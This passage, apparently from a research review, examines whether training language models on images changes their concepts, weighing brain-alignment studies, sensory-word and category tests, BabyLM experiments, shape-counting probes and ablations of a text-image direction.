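If we assume for illustration that the two models have a correlation of 0.5, VisualBERT's score is still 0.10 after controlling for BERT's similarities, which score 0.02. The test shows that BERT's similarities don't explain VisualBERT's score. It can't show whether the difference comes from the images or the captions VisualBERT was trained on.

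### Reading whole sentences

Wu and colleagues gave all their models only text and chose more closely related pairs of multimodal and text-only models. For Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, the developers had further trained all the weights of their own text-only models. Idefics2's developer instead adapted another developer's model, Mistral, using only LoRA, which restricts training to small adjustments. Idefics2 accordingly stayed closest to its text-only counterpart. The similarities between sentences in the two models correlated at 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the Qwen2 pair, 0.81 for the DeepSeek pair and 0.57 for two unrelated models.

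Participants read the sentences one at a time while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. The researchers focused on regressive saccades, the backward jumps readers make when they reread an earlier word, for example to resolve an ambiguity. A model's attention is the weight it gives to each earlier word when processing a later one. The researchers used each model's attention to predict how often people jumped between two words and how the brain responded about five seconds after a jump. They made each prediction for an article they had left out of the fitting.

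On average across the cortex, the multimodal and text-only models did almost equally well. The differences were not significant, and Wu and colleagues also tested whether they were small enough to ignore. All three pairs of models passed this test with limits of 0.01 and 0.005.

Without a noise ceiling, it is hard to know whether 0.01 is small. Suppose a perfect model would average 0.1 across the cortex. Two models that reached 50% and 60% of that score would get 0.05 and 0.06, a difference of 0.01. Averaging across the cortex also shrinks any difference between models, because much of the cortex has little to do with reading.

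Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL did predict backward eye movements better than their text-only counterparts, but Idefics2 did not. The gains were tiny, at 0.0016 and 0.0033 on a normalised measure of explained variation when the researchers used the models' word vectors instead of attention.

The researchers then asked whether images helped with visual sentences in particular. They scored each sentence by the average Lancaster vision rating of its content words. For each participant and sentence s, they calculated the multimodal model's advantage D in predicting brain activity and fitted

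$$D_s = \alpha + \beta V_s + \gamma L_s + \varepsilon_s$$

where V is the sentence's visual score in standard deviations, L adjusts for its length, α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. A positive β means that the advantage grows as sentences become more visual. It was 0.0017 for the Qwen2 pair and 0.0025 for the DeepSeek pair, both statistically significant, and slightly negative for Idefics2. The slope was positive for 32 of 50 participants with Qwen2 and 34 of 50 with DeepSeek. A smaller Qwen2 pair had a slope of 0.0005, which was not significant.

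Qwen2-VL's average advantage was 0.0030 in the most visual fifth of sentences and −0.0014 in the least visual fifth. DeepSeek-VL showed the same pattern, at 0.0022 and −0.0025. An average over all sentences can therefore hide a small advantage for visual content and a small disadvantage elsewhere. But visual scores explained only 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences in these two model pairs, so the effect, if real, is small.

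### Why the results differ

The studies mostly agree about generative models reading sentences. Neither Bavaresco and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues found a significant difference between Idefics2 and Mistral in that setting. The studies disagree mainly about older encoders such as VisualBERT, and about tests that give people and models single words.

VisualBERT scored lower than BERT in one study and higher in the other, however, so the type of model can't explain everything. BERT scored 0.23 with the 320 nouns and 0.02 with the 180 words in sentences. The nouns came in eight distinct categories, such as animals, tools and social events. A model can match much of the brain's arrangement by keeping these categories apart, and text is probably enough for that. The 180 words included verbs and adjectives, and the researchers who chose them had used GloVe, a text-based model, to spread them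 across many meanings.

The results also depend on the brain area. Carota, Nili and colleagues (2024), in *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, compared vectors derived from text with vectors derived from human experience. Both matched the brain's arrangement of action words in left frontal and temporal areas. For object words, only the vectors that included experience matched the left fusiform and angular gyri. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work in which multimodal models did better in language and social areas but not in visual ones. A study of one network can therefore reach a different conclusion from one that averages over the whole cortex.

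Some of the difference may come from the analysis. Bavaresco and colleagues reported each model's best layer, which they chose using the same scans as the comparison. In the language network, VisualBERT's best layer for words in sentences was its first, and its score was about zero in the last three. The model's advantage was greatest before it had done much to combine the word with its sentence. Wu and colleagues chose layers using only the articles in the training set, which is safer.

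Both Bavaresco studies also appear to treat each pair of words as an independent observation when testing for significance. But the pairs are not independent, because each of the 180 words appears in 179 of the 16,110 pairs. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are therefore less certain than the tests indicate, and another set of words might reverse them.

I would give the reading study the most weight on whether multimodal training changes how well models predict brain recordings, because it compares pairs of similar models and tests predictions on new text. But it doesn't show that images caused the differences. Qwen2-VL trained on about 1.4 trillion additional tokens of text and images and DeepSeek-VL on about 400 billion, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the additional text could be responsible.

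### What a better prediction means

A person who reads "the child sobbed in the doorway" may picture the scene, and the scanner records that imagery along with other brain activity. A multimodal model might predict the scan better than a text-only model because it has learned which words call up similar pictures, even if it understands no better why the child is sobbing or what would help. The advantage on visual sentences in the reading study fits this explanation well.

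Imagery may also affect scans of abstract words. *Indirect experiential grounding* reports that abstract scientific concepts with similar properties, as listed by participants, produced similar patterns of brain activity. About two thirds of the voxels involved lay in areas that also responded in a separate visual task. A model could therefore match activity in visual areas even for words that name nothing visible, but matching activity in these areas doesn't require training on images. Text-only Mistral reached 0.07 in the visual network when people read sentences, higher than LLaVA-NeXT or CLIP.

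Theories differ on whether imagery is part of a concept. If Barsalou is right that people understand words by partly re-enacting experience, a model that captures the imagery has captured some of the concept. But if imagery only accompanies understanding, capturing it is much weaker evidence of richer concepts. Scans of people blind from birth could help, since visual imagery could hardly explain a multimodal model's advantage in predicting their brain activity.

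Finding information in the brain also does not show that the brain uses it. Pohl and colleagues (2026) distinguish neural responses that are sensitive to a feature from functional responses, which other parts of the brain use. For example, an area might respond differently to "distress" and "relief" without contributing to a reader's judgment about who needs comfort. Likewise, a model's match with brain activity is not evidence that the brain uses the matching information.

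## Comparing the same model with and without images in training

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides visual training, so Xu and colleagues could only look for a pattern that training on images should produce. Researchers who train their own models can control what each one learns from. Comparing a released vision-language model with the text-only model its developers started from is cheaper, but the developers have usually made other changes besides adding images.

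### Mixing text and pictures in different amounts

Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch on combinations of text and multimodal data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. They measured language ability by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

Adding visual data to a fixed amount of text hardly changed perplexity, which improved slightly on web text like the training data and got slightly worse on a less familiar collection called Notes. Text helped vision much more. Models trained on the same visual data generated better images if they were also trained on text, probably because the test gives them a written prompt for each image.

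The researchers give a table of exact figures for a related comparison with models trained only on text or only on generating images from text. All the models in the table had a computing budget of $10^{21}$ operations.

| Measure | Multimodal model | Single-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Perplexity on Notes (lower is better) | 23.7 | 23.8 |
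| Image score, DPG-Bench (higher is better) | 0.622 | 0.598 |
| Distance from real images, FID (lower is better) | 39.3 | 41.5 |

Loss on web text fell by ln(13.6/13.3), or 0.022 per token, but this improvement depended on the architecture. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks, the text-only model did better, with a perplexity of 12.0 compared with 12.3. Training on images therefore neither helped nor hurt general text prediction much.

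The models' architecture may be part of the reason. In the default design, text and image tokens share attention layers but pass through separate feed-forward layers. Separating those layers improved perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 in one test, but it also limits how much images can change the way the model processes text. When the mixture-of-experts model learned its own division between text and images, most of its subnetworks specialized in text, especially in the early layers.

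Perplexity also averages over every token, so a large change in a few concepts could barely affect it. Suppose one token in a thousand is a word for a feeling, and training on pictures lowers the loss on each of those words by 0.5. Perplexity would fall only from 13.600 to 13.593. The experiment is good evidence that visual data need not damage a model's language, but it can't show whether the model's concept of distress changed.

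### Sensory words and questions

Yang and colleagues tested sensory knowledge by comparing each text-only model with a vision-language model built on it. The tests contained no pictures.

Their word test has 349 triples, each made up of a sensory adjective, a synonym and an opposite, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passes an item if its vector for the adjective is closer to the synonym than to the opposite, so guessing would score 50%. Telling synonyms from opposites is hard to learn from text because opposites appear in the same kinds of sentences, such as "The wall is black" and "The wall is white".

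Their second test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. The questions include whether frying or steaming fish is louder and which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. The table gives the percentage correct for the text-only model first and the vision-language model second.

| Pair | Word triples | All questions | Visual questions | Other questions |
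|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B / LLaVA-1.6 | 57.59 / 58.45 | 38.25 / 41.64 | 32.60 / 35.25 | 52.38 / 57.63 |
| Mistral-7B / LLaVA-1.6 | 67.05 / 66.76 | 42.96 / 45.64 | 31.40 / 35.90 | 71.88 / 70.00 |
| Qwen2-7B / Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.32 / 63.04 | 49.36 / 51.00 | 39.85 / 41.70 | 73.13 / 74.25 |
| Qwen2-72B / Qwen2-VL-72B | – | 62.32 / 63.89 | 52.75 / 54.45 | 86.25 / 87.50 |
| Qwen-7B / Qwen-VL-Chat | 61.32 / 61.60 | – | – | – |
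| BERT / VisualBERT | 72.21 / 64.18 | – | – | – |

The vision-language models gained an average of 2.32 points on the questions, which Yang and colleagues do not consider a clear advantage. People scored 86%, and the best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. On the word triples, VisualBERT did much worse than BERT, and the other pairs differed by less than a point.

I think "no clear advantage" slightly understates the question results. The vision-language model scored higher in all four pairs, and the average gain was 2.7 points on visual questions and 1.4 on the others, as one would expect if pictures helped. But training without pictures can change the scores just as much. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2-7B scored 1.54 points lower than the original on the questions and 2.87 points higher on the triples. This version may be the fairer match for Qwen2-VL-7B, which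 also had instruction training. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 3.18 points higher than this version on the questions and 3.15 points lower on the triples.

CLIP scored highest on the visual words, at 75.37% compared with 70.44% for BERT. Contrastive training may explain this. If a photograph shows a black wall, "a white wall" is a wrong caption, so the loss pushes apart two words that ordinary text would bring together. On words for the other senses, where photographs help less, CLIP scored 65.07% and BERT 74.66%. CLIP has no text-only version for comparison, so its captions or its training task could also be responsible. Still, CLIP's advantage on visual words but not on the others suggests that pictures can improve how a model relates words whose meanings look different.

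Practice on the questions had a much larger effect than visual training. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on part of the question set, its score on the rest rose from 58% to 79%. The same method did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models, but the GPT-4o-mini result shows that a low score on sensory questions doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks sensory training.

### Using knowledge of categories

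Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found more consistent gains on text questions about categories. They turned the annotations of 1,342 photographs into written descriptions and replaced objects in the questions with broader categories. For example, a description might mention a dog on a surfboard, and the question might ask whether the scene contains any mammals.

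To get credit for an item, a model had to answer that question and four versions with wrong categories, such as "fruits", all correctly. Random yes-or-no guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. The vision-language model did better in six of the seven matched pairs, all except LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna. Most vision-language models scored close to chance without the descriptions, so they hadn't simply memorised answers from the original picture questions.

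The vision-language models might have known more about categories or been better at using the same knowledge. Qin and colleagues found little sign of extra knowledge. When they asked direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The arrangement of words in the two models' vocabularies was also nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 within pairs. Both models matched WordNet, a reference hierarchy of word meanings, about equally well, and the vision-language models did not place words such as "dog" and "mammal" closer together than the text-only models did.

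The researchers found differences between Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version when they looked at words in context. They measured how much closer "dog" in the description was to "mammal" in the question than to the wrong categories. In many layers, this measure predicted correct answers better for the vision-language model than for the text-only one. The vision-language model also separated questions with right and wrong categories more cleanly. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training left the knowledge largely unchanged but helped the model use it.

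This is evidence that training with images can improve how a model uses a concept without improving the concept's fit. In the case of distress, a model might already know that crying can be a sign of distress, and become more likely to make the connection when a story mentions someone wiping her eyes. But the study covered only things that appear in photographs, and the researchers removed many concepts because their categories were too abstract.

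It is also uncertain whether pictures caused the gain. Qin and colleagues found that the vision-language model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses among equines. The slope for this relationship was 0.52 (standard error 0.19), compared with a nonsignificant 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the text-only model. But if we treat the two estimates as independent, their difference is only 1.1 times its standard error, so we can't conclude that visual similarity mattered more for the vision-language model.

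Practice could also be the cause. Vision-language models often train on questions about scenes, which could teach them to check a question against a scene even when the scene is described in words. The test without descriptions rules out memorised answers but not this more general skill.

### Concrete and abstract questions

If pictures enrich concepts, they should help most with words for things people can see. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) tested this in *Grounded Concreteness* by comparing two Llama 3.1 text models with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them. All four models answered questions from seven text benchmarks on subjects such as science, physical common sense and social situations. The researchers scored each question's concreteness by averaging human ratings of its words on a five-point scale.

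In the smaller pair, the vision model's accuracy was 77.5% and the text model's was 68.0%. In the larger pair, the figures were 85.5% and 78.8%. The vision model's advantage grew as the questions became more concrete, and was greatest in the most concrete of six groups. Roy and colleagues report on their poster that, in the smaller pair, the advantage grew from each group to the next.

These gains are several times larger than those Yang and colleagues found, and I doubt that pictures explain them. The vision models led even on the least concrete questions, so something improved their answers generally. According to Qin and colleagues, Meta argued in its Llama 3 paper for freezing the language part during visual training. If Meta froze it here, both models in a pair should give the same answers to prompts without images, and the gap must come from how the researchers ran or scored the models.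 If Meta didn't, further training of any kind could have raised the scores. Qin and colleagues also found a difference between the smaller Llama models on direct category questions, but that doesn't tell us the cause.

The relation to concreteness could have other explanations. Roy and colleagues gave the maximum concreteness score of 5 to names missing from the ratings, so a question full of historical names could count as highly concrete. They also pooled the benchmarks. If the concrete groups contained more questions about physical common sense and the abstract groups more about social situations, a difference between benchmarks could look like an effect of concreteness.

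The researchers also mapped the models' internal vectors in two dimensions, using a method called t-SNE, and measured how spread out words of similar concreteness were. The table gives the spread for the text model first and the vision model second.

| Words | Smaller pair | Larger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstract | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| Middle of the scale | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
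| Most concrete | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.77 |

Roy and colleagues describe the effect as largest for the most concrete words, but the most abstract words tightened slightly more in both pairs. If the change is real, it isn't specific to things people can see. Distances on a t-SNE map are also hard to interpret, because the method mainly preserves which items are close neighbours.

The models' ratings fit the prediction better. When Roy and colleagues asked the larger models to rate the concreteness of words, the average divergence from human ratings was 9.4 for the vision model and 10.1 for the text model. The vision model's agreement with people rose clearly with concreteness, while the text model's trend was weaker and not significant. This resembles GPT-4's large gain on concreteness in Xu and colleagues' study, though the same doubts about further training apply.

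### Learning from little text

Images might matter more when a model is trained on little text. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) found that they helped models learn word meanings in that setting. Later attempts to build on this idea, many of them from the BabyLM Challenge, have had modest results. The challenge is an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child hears, or 10 million in its smaller version.

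The BabyLM challenge used to have a multimodal track, but most entries failed to beat the organisers' own models, according to *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026). For the 2025 round, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil trained models on 50 million words of text plus captioned images (*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, 2025). These models beat earlier baselines but fell behind on text-only tests of grammar, so the researchers merged them with a text-only model to recover that ability. *Looking to Learn* (2025) describes a model that adjusts how much it relies on the picture for each token. It was competitive under the rules of the track, but two of the benchmarks proved poorly suited to multimodal models. The 2026 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), lists two tracks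 defined by amount of text and a new multilingual track, but no multimodal track.

Bylinina's own experiment separates the effect of images from the effect of captions better than most. A language model normally starts with random vectors for its words. For words that label regions of images in existing datasets, Bylinina instead averaged an image encoder's output over each word's regions and used the result as the word's starting vector. The model then trained only on text, about 10 million words. The image encoders had learned from images without captions, so the images added no sentences to the model's training.

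Bylinina tried three encoders and three vocabulary sizes. In all nine combinations, the visual start improved scores on a test of knowledge about objects, such as that bananas are yellow. The average gain was 1.30 points. When she retrained one pair of models three times, the gains were 1.46, 1.05 and 0.77. Grammar scores did not change consistently.

She then built a test of colour, material, size and shape, in which a model has to prefer "a cucumber is green" to "a dune is green". Starting with visual vectors raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.9 points in three runs. But she couldn't trace the gain to the words that had received visual vectors, because these were also the most frequent words. Once she adjusted for frequency, pairs of nouns with and without visual vectors gained equally, by about one point. Creating images for another 1,155 words brought no further gain, but the resulting vectors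 were so similar to one another that this is weak evidence about whether better images would help.

Training moved the words far from their visual starting vectors, leaving a cosine of only about 0.15 between a word's final vector and its first. Yet the similarities between words still correlated at 0.31 with those between their original visual vectors, compared with 0.10 in the model that started at random. So the pictures had a lasting effect on how the words were arranged relative to one another, and text alone produced little of that arrangement. These correlations don't show whether the words moved closer to a human arrangement.

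The results for abstract vocabulary are mixed. Words such as "every" and "three" also appear in image labels, so they received visual vectors too. The model got better at predicting hidden function words, and its loss on them fell by 0.080. But its scores fell by an average of 0.8 points on grammar items that depend on an abstract word, while rising by 0.8 on items that depend on a concrete one. In a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose by 6.5 points on questions about number and fell by 1.4 on questions about social properties, the category closest to distress. Both groups of questions are small, and Bylinina treats even the gain on number as speculative.

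### Forgetting and other side effects

A model that learns from captions can lose skills it learned earlier from ordinary prose, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the new data. If that data consists of short captions, nothing prevents the changes from damaging the model's handling of long arguments or unusual grammar.

Qin and colleagues report that most studies found that multimodal training harms text-only performance, though the evidence is mixed. FLAVA, a model trained on images and text, scored about 8 points higher than its text-only base on a set of language tests. Molmo, a vision-language model, did worse than its Qwen base on text-only benchmarks such as MMLU. Developers can prevent this loss by freezing the language model, but then images can't change its concepts either. Any visual training that could enrich the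 model's concept of distress therefore also risks harming its other language skills.

Forgetting can hide a real gain, and extra training can create a false one. The difference in score between a vision-language model and its text-only counterpart is roughly

$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \Delta_{\text{pictures}} + \Delta_{\text{captions}} + \Delta_{\text{practice}} - \text{forgetting}$$

although the effects may not simply add up. Suppose pictures improve a model's answers about distress by 3 points, practice with questions adds 2, and forgetting costs 5. The two models would score the same even though the pictures had helped. With no help from pictures, 4 points from practice and 1 point of forgetting, the vision-language model would lead by 3. Freezing and merging address forgetting, but they don't separate pictures from practice. For that, a third model trained on the captions without the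 pictures would also need the same practice questions.

The choice of test also matters. Many language benchmarks measure grammar or school knowledge, which training on images probably wouldn't improve, so the models could do equally well on them and still differ in their concepts. Questions about rotated digits are about vision, but they require the model to work out a movement step by step, and a collection of still photographs contains few examples of that. A useful test for the concept of distress would describe something a person might recognise from sight, such as a guest who keeps straightening the cutlery, and ask how the guest feels. Text-only models might pass that too, since novelists write such scenes, but a difference between matched models would at least be relevant to whether images enrich the concept.

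### What the designs have in common

The studies differ in almost every respect, but where visual training helps on text-only tasks, it tends to help with visible properties. CLIP's strength was in visual words, the average gain on Yang and colleagues' questions was larger for the visual ones, and Bylinina's models improved at colour and shape but not at grammar. The Llama results fit this pattern, although I give them little weight. In the better-controlled comparisons, the gains are about one to three points. I find Bylinina's study the most convincing, despite its tiny models, because it used no captions and repeated runs gave similar results. But its result may not hold for every method. She notes that Lin and colleagues (2026) added visual information differently and found no effect on the original version of her cucumber test.

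There is less agreement on whether pictures change a model's concepts or only its use of them. Bylinina's visual vectors had a lasting effect on how words were arranged, while Qin and colleagues found almost no change in that arrangement. The amount of text used in training could explain the difference. Bylinina's models were trained on about 10 million words, so text had not yet fixed the positions of most words. Qin and colleagues' models had completed ordinary language-model training before training on pictures. If text fixes most of the arrangement first, pictures may change little except how readily the model applies it. This explanation would also fit Zhuang and colleagues' finding that images help when text is scarce, but nobody has tested it by adding the same pictures at different points in one model's training.

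If the pattern holds for emotion, visual training should improve a model's knowledge of hunched shoulders and crumpled faces more than its knowledge of what causes distress or how to relieve it.

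## Whether visual structure is used when the input is only text

A model that has learned from pictures how things look could draw on that knowledge while reading plain text, much as a person may picture a character's posture before judging how she feels. Two studies tested whether models do something similar with questions about shapes and space, and their results seem to disagree. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) found that visual training did not help models answer such a question. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that multimodal models rely on visual structure to answer these questions.

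### Counting shapes from coordinates

Singh and colleagues distinguish weak multimodality, where a model can answer questions about an image, from strong multimodality, where visual training also improves how the model handles text. To test for strong multimodality, they needed a problem that they could pose in words or as a picture, but that is much easier to solve from the picture.

A program places rectangles and trapeziums on a page, rotates them, and writes Python code that would draw them. Each line of the code draws one edge between two points, and the edges come in random order. The model has to count the rectangles and the trapeziums, and gets credit only if both counts are right. In the image version, it sees the finished drawing.

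One of their examples has an edge from (1.03, 0.00) to (79.01, 1.54) and another from (79.01, 1.54) to (77.98, 53.53). The edges share an endpoint, so they belong to the same shape. Subtracting the coordinates gives the directions (77.98, 1.54) and (−1.03, 51.99). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the results gives about −0.3, close enough to zero for a right angle, so the shape is a rectangle. The same calculation for the other shape gives 725 and a corner of about 104 degrees, so it is a trapezium. Anyone looking at the drawing could tell the two shapes apart at once.

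The researchers chose these two shapes because both have four corners. A model can count shapes without picturing anything, by following edges until they form a closed loop. The largest model counted them well when it could write out its reasoning. Telling the two shapes apart also requires some estimate of the angles.

The researchers compared two matched pairs of text-only and multimodal models, Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral. The models answered from the code alone, from the code after some solved examples, or with examples and a chance to reason. In every condition, the multimodal models did about as well as the text-only ones, and both did far worse than the multimodal models did with the drawing. The multimodal models could therefore recognise and count the shapes in the drawing, but visual training hadn't taught them to do so from coordinates. LLaVA got 6% right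 even with the drawing, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

This isolates the effect of training, but the test may not be sensitive. Solving the text version takes careful bookkeeping and arithmetic, so a model with a slightly better sense of the scene could still get one of the two counts wrong. If both models score near the bottom, a small benefit from visual training would be hard to detect.

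### What the probes could read

Probes can detect visual structure that is too weak to produce correct answers. Singh and colleagues averaged each model's vectors over the code and trained one linear probe to predict the number of rectangles, from zero to eight, and another to predict the number of trapeziums.

They also trained a probe, with the same kind of loss as CLIP, to match each piece of code with its drawing, using vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The probe had to find the right drawing among 256, so guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

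Both probes did much better on the trained models than on a randomly initialised one, especially in the middle layers, but they generally did no better on the multimodal models than on the text-only ones. The second probe showed the same pattern with captioned photographs, so the result doesn't depend on the unusual drawings.

Text training alone had therefore produced some visual structure, and visual training hadn't added to it. Consistent with this, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained only on text acquire knowledge about the visual world, which lets them learn vision tasks from relatively little multimodal data.

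It is less clear why the models' skill with drawings didn't carry over to code. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* suggests that the backbone represents images and text too differently, and reports that no linear transformation can align the two. He and colleagues did capture some shared content with linear maps between separate models, but such maps can still leave a good deal unmatched.

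### Training a model to predict what it would have seen

Singh and colleagues next tried to teach the missing skill. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a teacher that received the drawing and a student that received only the code. At the point where an answer would begin, they trained the student to have the same internal state as the teacher. For a model with K layers and vectors of d entries, the loss for one example is

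$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\left\lVert \hat{h}_{\text{student}}^{(\ell)} - \hat{h}_{\text{teacher}}^{(\ell)}\right\rVert^2$$

where ĥ is the internal state at layer ℓ, scaled to length one. This is self-distillation, because the model learns from a copy of itself. Neither copy received the question or the counts during this training, and no drawing had more than four shapes.

The student then took the counting test with up to eight shapes. It usually did better than both the original multimodal model and the text-only one, even on drawings with more shapes than it had trained on. The gains were modest when the prompt included solved examples. However, the student's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 72.5% to 70.1%.

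This result answers the objection to the earlier null result that text had already taught the model all the visual structure it could learn. If it had, the drawings should have added nothing. However, unlike the other models, the student had also practised on many pieces of code like those in the test. The teacher's state contains information about the number of shapes, so the student may have learned to count them from code without anything like picturing the scene. Training a second student on the same code with mismatched drawings would show how much the right drawings contributed.

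*Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a related method for improving a language model by aligning its representations with those of vision models during training. Both methods reward a change in how the model represents text. Ordinary training on questions about images rewards only correct answers, which a model can give without changing how it represents text.

### Removing a direction between text and images

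Zhang and colleagues started with trained multimodal models and removed part of their internal state. They averaged a model's vectors for text and for images, and took the direction from one average to the other:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}\rVert}$$

While the model answered a question with no image, they changed its internal state h to

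$$h - \alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

With α = 1, this is the ablation described in the first section. A smaller α removes only part of the component along v. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 2. Setting α = 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v, and α = 0.5 gives (1.4, 0.2), whose component along v is 1, half the original.

If a model uses visual structure along v, removing that structure should lower accuracy more on spatial questions, which invite a mental picture, than on control questions about logic. The researchers measured this by subtracting the change in accuracy on the spatial questions from the change on the control questions.

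Their main example is Chameleon-7B, which learned from text and image tokens in one shared vocabulary. In the spatial task, navigate, the model reads a list of steps and turns and must say whether they lead back to the starting point. Removing v at one early layer lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.6 points and raised it by 5.6 on boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)", a difference of 33.2 points. The next table gives this difference for seven of the ten model configurations. For Chameleon, Liquid and Emu3, it compares navigate with boolean expressions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it compares questions about coloured objects with a logic puzzle about liars. The main run on Janus-Pro covered five tasks.

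| Model | How the researchers built v | α | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | From the model's table of token vectors | 1.0 | 33.2 |
| Chameleon-30B | From real photographs with text | 1.0 | 33.2 |
| Liquid | From artificial image tokens | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| Emu3 | From artificial image tokens | 0.5 | 20.8 |
| BAGEL | From its image-generation path, with photographs | 0.5 | 16.8 |
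| Janus-Pro | From its image-generation path, with photographs | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | From images of random pixels | 1.0 | 30.0 |

In Chameleon-7B, removing any one of 101 random directions never had as large an effect as removing v. But removing v also changed the state more, because v accounted for 0.13% of the state's squared length at the layer where removal did most harm, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts for only about 0.024% on average. The researchers therefore rescaled 20 random removals so that each took away as much as removing v did. The average difference was then −1.9 points, compared with 15.2 for v in the same test, so the direction mattered and not just the size of the change.

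The Chameleon-7B result is weaker evidence about reasoning than the drop in accuracy suggests. Navigate is a yes-or-no task, and the model got 42% right before the intervention, worse than guessing, and about 14% after it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on such tasks partly reflects changes in which answers the model gives, or whether it answers at all.

Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence. On two sets of perspective-taking questions, which ask where things would be from another viewpoint, removing v lowered its accuracy from 59% to 27% and from 69% to 26%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model still gave a complete answer almost every time, and removing random directions instead changed its accuracy by at most 4 points.

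### Whether images put the structure there

A multimodal model can depend on v without having learned to do so from images. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same directions from text-only models.

Removing Chameleon's direction from the same early layers lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.2 points in Chameleon-7B but only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B. The researchers concluded that multimodal training had introduced the dependence on this direction. But Chameleon was trained from scratch, so although its design resembles LLaMA's, the two don't share weights and aren't a matched pair in the sense used here. Separately trained networks can store the same information along different directions, and a direction from one has no particular meaning in the other. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B would therefore probably do little, whether or not LLaMA-7B had similar visual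 structure. The researchers say that moving directions between unrelated model families gives a null result by default.

The Qwen models allow a fairer comparison because each multimodal version was built from a text-only one. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B produced an 18.5-point difference between spatial and control questions. Removing Qwen3-VL-8B's direction from the text-only Qwen3-8B produced a difference of about 34 points, slightly more than the 30.0 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In both families, the text-only model already depended on this direction.

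Zhang and colleagues argue that visual training amplified and "purified" this structure. The evidence for purification is that the intervention also lowered accuracy by about 5 points on every task in Qwen3-8B, but didn't lower accuracy on the control questions in Qwen3-VL-8B. The evidence for amplification is weaker, since the difference between spatial and control questions was no larger in the multimodal model. Qwen3 is also an uncertain baseline, because its developers haven't fully described its training data.

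### What a model encodes and what it uses

The probes in the shape-counting study measured what models encode, and the ablations measured what they use. Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to the same directions. Their probe used a single number, the component along v, to classify whether the model was reading a navigate question or a boolean expression.

| Model | Probe accuracy along v | Effect of removing v |
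|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, early layer | 1.00 | Hurts spatial questions more |
| BAGEL, image-understanding path | 0.73 | No selective effect |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 | Hurts spatial questions more |

BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images. The direction for its understanding path carried readable information that the model did not seem to depend on specifically for spatial questions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe got almost nothing from v and did much better with random directions, averaging 0.83, yet removing v caused large losses. A model can depend on a direction even if a probe finds little in it, perhaps because later layers use the direction to find or combine information stored elsewhere.

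A second set of probes tested for the walker's final position while the model processed a navigate question. In all ten configurations, the probes identified whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the starting point with 83% to 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Probe accuracy was highest for Emu3, at 90%, but the model answered only 12–18% of the same questions correctly.

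Emu3 may therefore encode the position without being able to use it. But in eight of the ten configurations, the probe worked best at the first layer, before the model could have done much reasoning. The probe may have picked up simple cues, such as how often the instructions mention going backwards, rather than a position the model had computed.

### Whether the two results conflict

Ablation can show what a trained model depends on, but finding out what visual training added requires comparing the model with its text-only counterpart. Suppose that both models answer 70% of spatial questions correctly, and that removing v lowers the multimodal model's score to 45% and the text-only model's to 69%. The multimodal model depends on v, but visual training hasn't made it more accurate. The training may have only moved an existing ability onto a new direction.

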